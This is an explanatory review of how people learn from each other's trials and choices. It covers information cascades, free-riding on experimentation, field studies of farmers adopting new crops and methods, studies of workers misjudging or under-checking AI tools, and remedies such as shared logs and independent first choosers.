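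Sharing information raised earnings on balance. Pairs with a common option earned 20% more than their controls and trios 45% more, though luck plays a large part in earnings and the result for pairs is only marginally significant. The temptation to free-ride was small in money terms. In theory, a person in a pair that cooperated perfectly could expect 94 Australian cents more per game than someone playing alone, and free-riding would cost her at most 27 of those cents. Workers who risk a bad quarter by testing a tool have stronger reasons to leave the testing to others.

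### Too many signals, too few trials

People gathered too much information in one experiment and too little in the other, but the two findings use different benchmarks. Kübler and Weizsäcker's subjects bought more one-off signals than theory predicts for selfish people. Hoelzemann and Klein's subjects tried a common option less than a control group tried one that mattered only to themselves, but over the whole game they tried it about as much as theory predicts.

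Still, the difference between the two games suggests why people rely on each other in one and not in the other. Someone who sees only that Ann guessed "first urn" has to trust that she bought a signal and read it correctly, and subjects evidently had little confidence in that. A breakthrough that appears on everybody's screen requires no such trust. If that is the reason, workers who see only who uses a tool will check it more than is in their own interest, while those who see each other's results will be more willing to let others do the checking. None of these experiments varied only what people could see, so the explanation remains a guess.

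## Do people learn from each other's trials outside the laboratory?

The best field evidence comes from farmers. A farmer who tries a new crop or method risks part of a season's income on it, and her neighbours can see how it turns out. Researchers in several countries have found that farmers learn from their neighbours' trials, mainly while the crop or method is still new to them. There is weaker evidence that farmers avoid experimenting themselves and rely on their neighbours to do it.

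Neighbours often act alike for reasons other than learning. In 1957 the sociologist James Coleman and colleagues linked doctors' adoption of new antibiotics to their contacts with other doctors. But Conley and Udry (2008) note in *Learning About a New Technology* that Van den Bulte and Lilien later argued this effect disappears after accounting for the drug companies' marketing. If salespeople call on every doctor in a town, the doctors will start prescribing the drug at about the same time, whether or not they talk to each other.

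### Pineapples in Ghana

Conley and Udry studied three villages in southern Ghana where farmers were switching from maize and cassava to pineapples for export. The share of farmers growing pineapples rose from under 10% in 1990 to over 46% in 1997. Farmers disagreed about how much fertiliser to use, and the official recommendation was more than ten times what they used on average. The fruit on a plot has to ripen together, so a farmer gives every plant the same amount and can test only one amount per planting.

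Farmers can appear to learn from each other when they are only responding to the same growing conditions. Suppose damp soil makes fertiliser more profitable on one side of a village. A farmer there uses more of it and has a good harvest. A few months later, his neighbour plants on the same damp soil and also uses more. The neighbour seems to have learned from him, even if both always knew how much to use on wet ground.

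To separate the two, Conley and Udry asked each farmer whether he had ever gone to any of seven randomly chosen people in his village for advice. Some advisers farmed far from him, under different conditions. Pineapples have no strong season, so farmers plant at different times and the results of each harvest arrive on a known date. The researchers counted a harvest as good news if it earned more than similar plantings nearby typically did at about the same time. They also used the amounts of fertilizer that other nearby farmers had recently applied as a guide to local conditions.

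Farmers responded strongly to bad news. A typical farmer had a 13% chance of starting or stopping fertiliser between one planting and the next. That chance rose by 59 percentage points when his contacts' disappointing results with the amount he had used himself increased by one standard deviation (a measure of spread). Farmers also moved towards a different amount after good news about it. A one-standard-deviation increase in the researchers' index of such news changed spending by about 4 cedis per plant, compared with an average of 2 cedis.

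Only farmers new to pineapples reacted to good news in this way, and they paid attention to the results of experienced growers rather than other beginners. The same method showed no learning for maize and cassava, which farmers had grown for generations, so the pineapple result is less likely to come from some hidden feature of village life.

These farmers were doing more than copying their contacts, because they moved away from choices that had turned out badly for those contacts. But the sample was small, with 107 changes in fertiliser use by 47 farmers. All of them had chosen to grow pineapples, and people who hadn't might learn less from others.

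The growers had little reason to free-ride on each other's trials. Free-riding matters when people would otherwise test something partly to learn about it, but these farmers said they cared overwhelmingly about the return on the current planting. News also did not travel far, because villagers considered it improper gossip to discuss another farmer's affairs. Farmers therefore heard about a harvest from the person who grew it, so they were unlikely to count the same harvest twice.

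Farmers don't always use what their neighbours know. Conley and Udry cite an experiment in western Kenya by Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, who gave a random group of farmers information about how profitable fertiliser was. Information from neighbours and farmers' own experience both played a very limited role in decisions about fertiliser.

### Leaving the trial to the neighbours

The new seeds of India's Green Revolution offer a test of whether farmers try new things as often as would be best for their village. *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others* (Foster and Rosenzweig, 1995) used surveys that followed a nationally representative sample of rural households. It found that not knowing how to manage the seeds was a significant barrier to adopting them, and that this barrier shrank as farmers gained experience. The seeds also became more profitable for a farmer as her neighbours gained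 experience with them.

Profits are better evidence of learning than adoption is. The wish to conform could explain why neighbours plant the same seed, but not why the seed is more profitable for a farmer whose neighbours have grown it before. However, Conley and Udry point out that Foster and Rosenzweig had to treat a whole village as each farmer's source of information. Anything else that raised profits across the village over time, such as a more reliable supply of fertiliser, could be mistaken for learning.

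Foster and Rosenzweig also found that farmers do not fully take into account what the rest of the village gains from their experience. This information externality is behind free-riding, and it implies that farmers try new seeds less than would be best for the village. The finding does not show that any particular farmer was waiting for her neighbours to try the seeds first, because a farmer who ignored the village's gain would also plant too little of them.

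Farmers' decisions about growing sunflowers, a new crop in northern Mozambique, provide more direct evidence of waiting. *Social Networks and Technology Adoption in Northern Mozambique* (Bandiera and Rasul, 2006) compared these decisions with those of the farmers' family and friends. Each additional adopter among these contacts made a farmer more likely to grow the crop when few of them had adopted it, but less likely when many had.

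Free-riding would produce the fall in adoption among farmers with many contacts growing sunflowers, because they can wait a season and see all those contacts' harvests. The rise could come from learning or copying, or from shared circumstances. If sunflowers suited some places better, farmers there would have more adopting contacts and would also be more likely to adopt, so adoption would keep rising with the number of such contacts. Shared circumstances therefore explain the rise more easily than the fall, though other things could cause the fall, such as a local market that can't absorb many more sunflowers. Bandiera and Rasul also found that farmers who knew more about the crop were less influenced by other people's choices, which fits learning better than a wish to conform.

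*Innovation and diffusion of crops, inputs and techniques*, based on a 15-year survey of farmers, found that neighbours still strongly influenced adoption after the influence of government farm advisers had declined. But the benefit of learning from others tailed off once about 40% of local farmers used fertiliser, and at about 75% for improved seed. This could mean that farmers were waiting for others, or that they had little left to learn.

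### Learning that the benefit goes to others

People can also learn from each other that something is less useful to them than they had thought. Kremer and Miguel, in *The Illusion of Sustainability* (2007), studied a charity's programme that gave out deworming drugs at 75 primary schools in western Kenya, where more than 90% of the pupils had intestinal worms. The researchers divided the schools into three groups of 25, which started treatment in 1998, 1999 and 2001.

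In 2001 the researchers asked parents about their social contacts. Parents differed in how many families they knew at schools that had started the drugs early. Friendships had not determined which schools started first, so two families with the same number of contacts at the project's schools differed only by chance in how many of those contacts had early experience of the drugs.

Families with more contacts at early schools were less likely to have their children take the drugs, and more likely to say that the drugs were "not effective". Friends of friends had the same effect. But when Kremer and Miguel analysed the data without using the random order of the schools, contact with people who had recently been offered the drugs appeared to make a family more likely to take them. The results from India and Mozambique rely on comparisons without random assignment, so a similar bias could lead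 them to overstate how much neighbours encouraged adoption.

The likely explanation is that parents initially expected too much of the drugs. The drugs kill the worms in a child's body but don't prevent reinfection, and about three quarters of the benefit goes to other people, because treated children spread fewer worms. Parents also had to visit the school to give consent, and the drugs sometimes caused stomach ache or vomiting.

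In Kremer and Miguel's model, a family's belief is a weighted average of its initial expectation and its contacts' experiences. If each contact's experience is as reliable as the initial expectation, that expectation has a weight of 1/(N + 1) after the family hears from N contacts. Suppose a family expects to gain 10 from taking the drugs but would actually gain 4. On average, its estimate falls to 7 after one contact and to 6 after two. If the trouble of taking the drugs is equivalent to 6.5, the family accepts them after hearing from one contact but refuses them after hearing from two. Families with more schooling started out with more favourable views of the drugs, and additional contacts reduced their use more sharply.

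Families who refused the drugs were free-riding on other people's treatment rather than on their trials. Families learned from each other quite well, and what they learned made them less willing to take drugs that mostly benefited others. If they had mainly been copying, more contact with treated families would have made them more likely to accept the drugs. They could also have refused because their friends' treatment had already lowered their own risk of infection, but Kremer and Miguel judged that effect to be small, since worms spread through soil and water rather than from person to person.

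Charging for the drugs confirmed that families put little value on them. A fee averaging about $0.30 per child, a fifth of the programme's cost, cut use by 80%. Intensive health education didn't change behaviour.

### Is one informed neighbour enough?

In many villages, few people know anything about a new method. Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, tested how knowledge spreads from two trained farmers in each of 200 villages in Malawi. The method was pit planting, in which farmers sow maize in shallow pits, which hold water, instead of on ridges. Almost nobody in these villages used it, though it raised yields by an estimated 44% for the trained farmers who adopted it.

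Learning from others, like checking a tool, takes effort that is worthwhile only if it could change the farmer's choice. A 2018 draft of *Can Network Theory-based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* gives the example of a method that returns 30% more than it costs if it works, and nothing if it doesn't. A farmer should adopt it if she thinks the probability that it works is above 1/1.3, or 0.77. If she starts out thinking it is as likely to work as not, one contact's favourable report is enough when such reports are right more than 77% of the time. She needs two if they are right between 65% and 77% of the time, and at least three if they are less accurate.

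She therefore needs two reports if they are as accurate as the signals in the ten-worker office. If she knows only one informed person, she won't ask him, because she would reject the method whatever he said.

Knowledge can fail to spread through a village when farmers need more than one informed contact to learn it. Beaman and colleagues show this with a hypothetical network of eight farmers, two of whom receive training. If one informed contact is enough for a farmer to learn, 70% of the possible trained pairs spread the knowledge to everyone within two rounds. If farmers need two, 40% of the pairs inform nobody else, and even the best pair reaches only three of the other six.

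The researchers mapped who talked to whom about farming and randomly assigned 50 villages to each of four ways of choosing the two farmers. In one group, government farm advisers chose the pair as they normally would. In another, the researchers picked two well-connected farmers with contacts in common, which should work best if people need two informed contacts. In a third, they picked the pair that would work best if one contact were enough, usually one well-connected farmer and one on the fringes. In the last, they used distance between homes in place of the map of contacts. The table shows what other farmers in the villages did, adjusted for differences between the groups.

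| How the two farmers were chosen | Villages with another adopter, year 2 | Villages with another adopter, year 3 | Other farmers using the method, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the farm adviser | 42% | 54% | 7.5% |
| Two well-connected farmers | 67% | 85% | 11.1% |
| One well-connected, one on the fringes | 58% | 73% | 8.1% |
| By distance between homes | 53% | 73% | 8.8% |

The effect on whether the method spread at all is large. The differences in the last column are not statistically significant, and the third-year figures cover only 141 villages. The researchers interviewed about 30 households in each village, so a village with no recorded adopter may have had one they missed. In their simulation, which allows for this, about 85% of the villages where advisers chose the farmers would have had a recorded adopter by the second year if one informed contact were enough. That is twice the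 actual share.

Beaman and colleagues also compared individuals who had the same ties to the farmers the researchers would have picked for training, but differed in whether those farmers had been trained, which was random. They could do this because they knew which farmers they would have picked in every village, including those where somebody else received the training. In the first year, 22% of people with no tie to either trained farmer had heard of pit planting. People who knew both trained farmers were 8.4 percentage points more likely to have heard of it. For people who knew only one, the difference was 0.2 points.

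The evidence is weaker for adoption. In the second year, knowing both trained farmers raised adoption by 3.9 points and knowing one raised it by 1.2. The gap could be due to chance, and it was smaller in the third year. Almost any theory in which evidence accumulates would also predict a larger effect from two informed contacts than from one. The researchers say it is hard to distinguish a need for two contacts from other reasons why training well-connected farmers might help.

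The results show no sign of free-riding. People who knew two trained farmers had the best chance of learning from someone else's harvest, so they should have been the most tempted to wait, but they were the most likely to adopt in the second year. Simple copying doesn't explain the results well either, because only 30% of the trained farmers used the method in the first year. If they chose independently, neither of the two trained farmers in about half of the villages would have used it, leaving nobody to copy. People seem to have learned at least partly from conversation.

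The trained farmers received a gift worth $8 if they used pit planting in the first year, but nothing for teaching others. Only 5% of comparable untrained farmers used the method that year. Because the same farmers were trained and offered the gift, the experiment can't separate the two effects. According to the 2018 draft, about 31% of trained farmers were still using the method in the second and third years, when there was no gift, so the reward was not their only reason for using it. About seven in ten did not use it even with training and the offer of a gift, perhaps because digging the pits takes a lot of work in the first year.

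### Professionals and employees

The evidence of copying is clearer outside farming, where people often see what others decided but not how it turned out. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites a 2010 study by Zhang in which patients waiting for a transplant refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them had done so. A patient can see that others refused a kidney, but not whether their reasons apply to her. This is much closer to a cascade than anything in the farming studies. The survey also describes experiments in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's wrong choices instead of their own signals.

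A farmer who plants a bad seed loses part of her harvest, but an employee who uses a bad tool usually still gets paid, and the firm bears most of the loss. Employees may therefore be more willing than farmers to try something new, but may also have less reason to find out how it worked for others.

Suppose each worker in the ten-worker office gains 1 from a good tool but bears only a fifth of the loss of 1 from a bad one. She should adopt the tool if she thinks it is good with probability above 0.2/1.2, or 0.17. One unfavourable signal lowers that probability only to 0.30, so Ann adopts the tool whatever her signal, and a cascade starts with her. All ten workers then use the tool even if it is bad.

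The office would then have ten trials, more than a cautious group of farmers might have, but the workers could learn from them only by seeing each other's results or talking about them. An employee who fears blame for failing alone may instead avoid a tool that she would happily try on her own farm.

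## What does the use of AI at work show?

Like the employees just described, workers who use AI can often try a tool with little to lose, while the firm bears most of the risk. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that workers can badly misjudge what an AI tool does for them, and that they use it differently when somebody is watching them or counting how much they use it. There is much less evidence on whether they check its output, or whether their colleagues' habits affect how they check it.

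### What developers believed about their speed

In the ten-worker office, a worker's own evidence is right more often than not. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found a case where it wasn't. The researchers work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Between February and June 2025, 16 software developers listed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

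Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time a job took by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut the time by 20%, but jobs had actually taken 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were also wrong. Economists predicted time savings of 39%, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

The developers were fairly good at judging how long each job would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. But they misjudged what the tool contributed, which is what a colleague would ask them about.

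A mistake that most users share does more harm than a weak signal. Suppose that users report saving time with probability 0.9 if a tool really saves time and 0.8 if it doesn't. One favourable report then raises the belief that the tool saves time only from 0.50 to 0.53, and ten independent favourable reports raise it to 0.76. A newcomer who treated each report as a signal that is right 70% of the time would be almost certain after ten, like the naive observer of a cascade. The reports may also not be independent. The experts made the same mistake without taking part, so the developers' impressions may have come as much from a shared expectation as from experience.

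Some developers said that working with AI took less effort. A worker who accepts slower work because it is less tiring isn't making a mistake, as long as she knows it is slower.

The trial's jobs took about 490 hours, or about $74,000 of work at its rate of $150 an hour, and the confidence interval for the extra time still ran from 2% to 39%. A developer who repeated the experiment alone on 15 similar jobs would get an interval about four times as wide. If she found no difference, the tool might still be nearly halving her time or nearly doubling it. No single worker has much reason to pay for a proper test, even though thousands could use the result.

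### Newer tools and fewer comparisons

Developers now use much better tools than those in the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can do a coding job largely on their own. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the original developers' time by 18% and the new developers' time by 4%, but both confidence intervals include zero.

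The researchers think the true savings were probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back jobs they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose AI saves 40% of the time on a third of all jobs and nothing on the rest, saving 13% on average. If developers hold back half of the jobs where it helps, the measured saving will be only 8%. Some developers refused to take part at all, though the lower pay of $50 an hour probably contributed.

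As a tool spreads, it can become harder to find out how good it is. Somebody has to do some of the work without the tool to provide a comparison, and whoever does so gives up its benefits so that others can learn. This is the free-rider problem again, except that workers contribute by going without the tool instead of trying it.

TFD (2026) reanalysed the second trial in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a time saving of 6% overall, but 12% on jobs where the developers had predicted a large gain. By late 2025, developers' private judgements seem to have contained some information about where AI would help. However, both estimates come only from jobs that the developers were willing to submit.

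METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study published in November, avoids the problem of withheld jobs by giving everyone the same job. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster, and were randomly assigned either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had AI, the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with working unaided. But it shows how quickly a worker's experience can go out of date, as in the earlier model of a tool that keeps changing.

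Workers' own estimates of their gains from AI are large. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, half of whom regularly used Claude Code. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Gains in speed and value can differ a lot. For example, a researcher may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would have taken her ten, but she gains little if she would never have bothered to build it without AI.

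| When | People and tools | What they believed | What METR measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 developers, mostly Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 20% less time | 19% more time |
| From August 2025 | 10 of the same developers, newer tools | No comparable figure | 18% less time (from 38% less to 9% more) |
| From August 2025 | 47 new developers, newer tools | No comparable figure | 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more) |
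| February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers, various tools | 3 times as fast, with work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable | Not measured |
| Published November 2026 | Fable 5 against Opus 4.6 on one job | No comparable figure | 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 |

There are reasons to doubt the survey's figures. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Seven respondents gave a tenfold gain or more on at least two of the questions about value. The researchers could look at the public output of two of them, and were confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the first trial, which may have made them more accurate or just more cautious.

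### Checking the output without checking the tool

The developers in the first trial misjudged the AI tool even though they checked its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, most said they made major changes to clean up its code, and they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning its output.

Workers have different incentives to check a tool's output and to check the tool itself. A developer gets most of the benefit of checking a piece of code, because another developer usually reviews it before it enters the project and will tell her if it is bad. A test of whether the tool saves time would benefit every user, so the theory of free-riding predicts that workers will neglect such tests but not checks of the output. The trial fits this pattern, but its developers knew their projects unusually well and worked to high standards. An employee who uses AI to draft a routine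 report that nobody reads closely has less reason to check even the output.

Surveys can ask workers whether they have used AI output unchecked, but someone who once pasted in a paragraph without reading it and someone who never reads any of it would both have to say yes. People also want to look careful. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) cites a study by Ling, Kale and Imas in which people under-reported their use of AI even in a university survey. An admission of unchecked use is therefore more believable than a denial, and the share who admit to it is more likely to be too low than too high. The answers also don't show how often the unchecked work was wrong. METR asked its respondents how they review AI's work, but had not analysed their answers when it published the survey.

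Court filings with invented citations, which Tenev uses as an example, don't depend on what people say about themselves. But a count of them includes only the mistakes that lawyers missed and somebody else then caught. If the count tripled in a year, lawyers might be checking less, or three times as many might be using AI and checking as carefully as before. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many filings lawyers had written with AI, including those in which the lawyer caught the mistake in time.

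### Working in front of an evaluator

If workers worry about how using AI makes them look, they may follow its advice too little. Almog tested this in July 2025 by hiring 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to sort images into categories. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI system's recommendation, and could then change the answer. The job paid $10, and a personnel specialist's ratings helped decide which 30% of workers would get a second job at double the pay. Workers knew that the specialist was told to pick those who would be most accurate at the same task, again with AI.

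For some workers, chosen at random, the specialist saw only how accurate they were. For the others, she also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers whose switching was visible switched 26.2% of the time, compared with 30.5% for those whose switching was private, and were right 76.4% of the time, compared with 79.1%. Workers whose switching was visible also spent two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no better. On these figures, workers lost at least six right answers for every ten recommendations they turned down because the specialist could see their switching.

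The workers seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves. At the end, they could choose which of their qualities the employer's public feedback would stress. The share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled when the feedback would also show whether they had used AI more than average. Almog told a third group that he had assured the specialist of their good record, but they followed the AI no more than the other workers whose switching was visible.

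Their fear had some basis. Almog later had returning workers rate each other, with pay that depended only on their eventual partner's accuracy. These workers marked a colleague down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer. But three extra switches would have added about two right answers, so if the specialist judged as these workers did, following the AI more often would have raised a worker's rating.

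This behaviour works against herding on a common AI signal, but it can distort what colleagues learn from each other. Suppose that half the adopters in the ten-worker office hide their use of a tool. If Ann appears not to use it, Bob should put the probability that the tool is good at 0.43, because she may be using it in secret. If he doesn't know that people hide their use, he will put it at 0.30. He could then reject a good tool because his colleagues hid their use out of embarrassment. Almog's workers had no colleagues to watch, so the experiment doesn't show whether this happens.

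### Why a weak worker overrides a better algorithm

Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, shows that workers can rationally reject good advice. In his model, a manager sees an algorithm's forecast, the worker's forecast and, later, the outcome. Able workers forecast better than the algorithm, and less able ones forecast worse. Each worker knows whether he is able, but the manager doesn't, and the worker wants the manager to think he is.

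The firm would do best if only able workers overrode the algorithm. But an override would then prove that a worker was able, so less able workers would override it too. If they did so every time they disagreed with it, they would be wrong so often that following it would make them look better. In the stable outcome, they override it some of the time.

Suppose half the workers are able and forecast correctly 90% of the time, the other half are right 60% of the time, and the algorithm is right 75% of the time. When a less able worker's evidence disagrees with the algorithm, he overrides the algorithm about two-thirds of the time. If the less able workers always followed the algorithm, their accuracy would be 75% instead of 65%, and accuracy across all workers would be 82.5% instead of 78%.

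Colleagues also learn little from overrides when less able workers make them for show. If only able workers overrode the algorithm, anybody who saw an override could be 75% sure that the algorithm was wrong. When the less able do so too, that falls to 54%. Some workers in an office like this would therefore seem more independent than they are.

Almog's results support the general idea that following AI can hurt a worker's reputation, but the study didn't test which workers override AI. Reliance on AI fell at every level of experience on the platform, and the workers worried more about seeming unsure than about seeming unskilled.

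### Two hundred queries a month

Firms often have the opposite problem of few employees trying the tool. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large Chinese medical-device company that built an assistant on DeepSeek's language models to answer questions using company documents. The company opened the assistant to about 5,000 employees on 1 March 2025, and only 14.8% tried it in the first month. It then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. It warned employees the first time they fell short and fined them about 2% of average monthly pay for repeated failures.

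In April, 31.2% of employees used the assistant for the first time, and in May another 9.1% did. On these figures, about 45% still hadn't tried it by the end of May. The whole company got the target at once, so there was no comparison group, and some of the new users might have started without it.

Many employees did just enough to comply. Among those who used the assistant, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries in a month and 95% submitted no more than 220. Activity surged toward the end of the month, and 31% of queries were exact repeats or had nothing to do with work.

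In July, after complaints that 200 was too many, headquarters halved the target. Some branches applied the change at once, others later, and 15 kept the old target for the rest of the year. Gong and colleagues compared branches that had switched with those that hadn't, and estimated that the lower target cut usage by 29 queries per employee a month. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the drop. Sales per salesperson rose by 7%. Local personnel offices decided when to switch, so the branches may have differed in other ways, but their sales had followed similar trends before the change.

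Under a target like this, employees submit 200 queries whatever they think of the answers. The totals therefore mainly reflect the target, and use of the tool stops being evidence about the tool, as it does in a cascade. The requirement did get people to try the assistant, which groups tend to do too little of, but the study didn't measure whether they checked its answers.

### Two models of how unchecked use spreads

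Workers may stop checking AI output if their colleagues stop. Two theoretical papers from 2026 describe how this could happen, but neither contains workplace data.

Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 people who repeatedly choose to do a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or check it first. They learn the truth about the AI only when they check, and otherwise get a vaguer and rosier impression. The crucial assumption is that unchecked use becomes more appealing when a person sees others doing it. In a simplified version with only careful and unchecked use, the share u of people who don't check settles where

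u = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(su − c)))

Here s is the strength of the pull from others, c is the advantage of being careful when nobody else is using AI unchecked, and θ is how reliably people choose the option that looks better to them. Suppose θ is 10 and c is 0.3. If s is 0.3, the only stable outcome is that about 6% of people don't check. If s is 0.6, there are two stable outcomes, with about 7% or about 93% of people not checking. The same people with the same tool would end up at the higher figure if more than half of them start out not checking, and at the lower one if fewer than half do.

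In the full simulation, checking fell gradually rather than suddenly, because people differ. With a poor AI and hard tasks, the rate of checking fell from 29% to 0.2% as the pull from others rose from 0 to 0.6. When people only learned from each other's results, without this pull, linking them in a network left unchecked reliance about the same on average. The collapse in checking therefore comes from the assumption that people are drawn to others' carelessness, which the model can't test.

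Visible use can also discourage checking as it does in the ten-worker office, where Bob doesn't check because Ann's choice has already made him fairly confident in the tool. The two explanations predict different responses to seeing a colleague check. If workers treat the check as evidence about the tool, a favourable result should make them check less. In Biswas's model, seeing a colleague check makes checking more attractive. The online workers who volunteered more when they expected a colleague to volunteer behaved more as Biswas assumes, but they weren't using AI.

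An experiment could test how colleagues influence checking by randomly varying whether workers see colleagues use AI output without checking it, see them check it, or see neither, and then recording how often the workers check it themselves. Biswas suggests estimating this influence from records of AI-assisted work over time, by measuring how each person's checking responds to what they have seen others do. Software logs could supply some of this data, such as whether a user opened the document that the AI cited.

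*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) treats checking AI output as a prisoner's dilemma. Each worker does better by leaving it to others, although everyone would be better off if they all checked.

Hila adds that the habit of not checking can become harder to give up as it spreads. In the model, the benefit of delegating work to AI is the quality of the result divided by the effort it takes, plus a bonus that grows with the number of people who delegate, because those who do fit in with each other's pace and methods. If the effort is 0.5 and quality falls from 0.9 to 0.6 as the share who delegate rises from none to all, quality divided by effort falls from 1.8 to 1.2. But if the bonus rises from 0 to 1, the total benefit rises from 1.8 to 2.2, so people have more reason to delegate even though the work is worse.

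Hila doesn't treat this outcome as inevitable, since a minority who care about understanding or accuracy may go on checking, and institutions can set rules. The paper assumes the payoffs that create the dilemma. To test whether they exist, researchers would first need to measure whether workers who check fall behind colleagues who don't, in output or pay, and whether errors in shared work become more common as more people delegate.

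### Has anyone tested coordinated shirking?

Tenev predicts that once enough of a firm's workers have a tool, the firm can no longer afford to dismiss those who skip the check, and workers stop checking. A test would have to measure checking at different levels of adoption in firms that punish failure, and none of these studies does. METR's developers checked a great deal, but they were contributing to open-source projects, and no employer was threatening to replace them. Almog's workers were easy to replace, but he varied what an evaluator could see rather than how many people had the AI.

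The Chinese company comes closest, because it gave an AI assistant to thousands of employees at once and threatened to punish those who missed a usage target. It lowered the target after widespread complaints, when many employees had still never used the assistant. This looks a little like a manager who can't enforce a rule because too many people break it. But the rule was about using the assistant, not checking it, and the penalty was a small fine, which a firm can impose on any number of people without having to replace them.

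A proper test could use a company that gives a tool to a different share of staff in each branch. The researchers could plant a few known errors in the tool's output and count how many workers catch them, instead of relying on what workers say. If Tenev is right, checking should drop sharply once the share of staff using the tool passes some threshold, and that threshold should be lower where staff are harder to replace. There should be no drop where workers earn a large enough part of what they produce. In Biswas's model, checking would depend on what workers see their colleagues doing, however easy the workers are to replace.

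## What can be done so that someone checks and everyone hears?

Some remedies get workers to pass on the evidence they already have, and others get somebody to gather more.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share reasons as well as choices | Evidence not passed on | Time, and less reason to check for oneself | Farming villages, informally |
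| Have a first group judge independently | Evidence not passed on | That group can't learn from each other | Models and simulations only |
| Let junior members speak first | Evidence not passed on | The best-informed view comes last | Some courts, by custom |
| Name or pay a tester, or reward early users | Evidence not gathered | The fee, and making sure the tester really checks | Villages in Malawi, together with training |
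| Design recommendations that send people to untested options | Evidence not gathered | Withholding information | A navigation app does something similar |
| Bring in an outside evaluator | Evidence not gathered | Funding, and reliance on one verdict | AI companies |

### Sharing reasons as well as choices

If each worker in the ten-worker office, when she makes her choice, writes one line in a shared log saying what she found, the tenth worker is right 90.1% of the time, compared with 75.3% if she sees only the earlier workers' choices. On average, 8.2 of the ten choose correctly, compared with 7.4.

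Sharing only some of what workers know helps less. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if each person learns the private signal of only the person just before her, a wrong cascade can still form and last forever. The same is true if asking a colleague for her reasons takes even a little effort, because at some point copying her becomes easier than asking. Writing in the log should therefore be part of adopting the tool, so that nobody has to ask.

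The best field evidence for this remedy comes from the pineapple farmers in Ghana, who learned from each other's harvests. But sharing gives workers less reason to gather their own evidence. Sharing can stop once the group knows enough. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) models AI agents that reveal their private observations for a while to delay herding, then switch to copying.

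### Choosing before seeing what others chose

*Optimizing Information in the Herd* (Sgroi, 2002) studies what happens when a planner makes some people choose before they can follow anyone. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational quarantine.

Suppose the first three workers in the office choose without seeing each other's choices. Each follows her own signal, so the fourth worker can infer all three signals from their choices. The majority of the three is right 78.4% of the time, the same as if they had shared their signals. If all three agree, the fourth worker follows them whatever her own signal. If they split two to one, she is in the same position as Bob after Ann's choice, and tosses a coin if her signal goes against the majority.

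Ann and Bob lose nothing by this arrangement, because they would be right 70% of the time anyway. Carol's chance of being right falls from 74.2% to 70%. Everyone after her gains, and the tenth worker is right 81.7% of the time.

| Arrangement | How often the tenth worker is right | Average number right out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees all earlier choices | 75.3% | 7.40 |
| The first two choose independently | 80.6% | 7.79 |
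| The first three choose independently | 81.7% | 7.77 |
| The first four choose independently | 85.0% | 7.87 |
| The first five choose independently | 85.9% | 7.77 |
| Everyone sees all earlier signals | 90.1% | 8.19 |

A first group of four gives more than half the benefit of full sharing, without anyone having to explain her choice. Four works better than three or five because an odd-sized group can split by one vote, and the next worker may then toss a coin, which partly hides her signal.

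Bahar, Arieli and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Issue Social Learning*, simulated larger groups in which signals are right 60% of the time. With 30 people, the best size for the first group was 10, and 70% of choices were correct. With 100 people, the best size was 30, and 79% were correct. Having people choose in layers, seeing the choices of earlier layers but not of their own, added about two percentage points.

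These designs require the organiser to know who will choose first. Bahar and colleagues also studied cases where nobody knows the order. They made a few people hubs, who could see everyone and be seen by everyone, while the rest could see only the hubs. In a simulated group of 1,000 with 20 hubs and signals that were right 60% of the time, 92% of choices were correct, compared with 69% when everyone could see everyone. The simulated people followed the majority of the choices they could see, counting their own signal as one vote.

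Checking and sharing the results are easier when workers can reverse their choice. Everyone in the office can write down a judgment on the first day, see the tally, and then follow the majority, which will be right 90% of the time.

The case for independent first groups rests on theory and simulation. The closest laboratory evidence is the network-density experiment described earlier, in which groups that saw fewer earlier choices were less often nearly all wrong, but also less often nearly all right. Sgroi explains firms' promotions as attempts to overcome herding and increase sales, and considers sellers of worthless products as well as good ones. A vendor who picks the first group may undermine it by choosing people who would have adopted the tool whatever their evidence, since others learn little from such people's choices.

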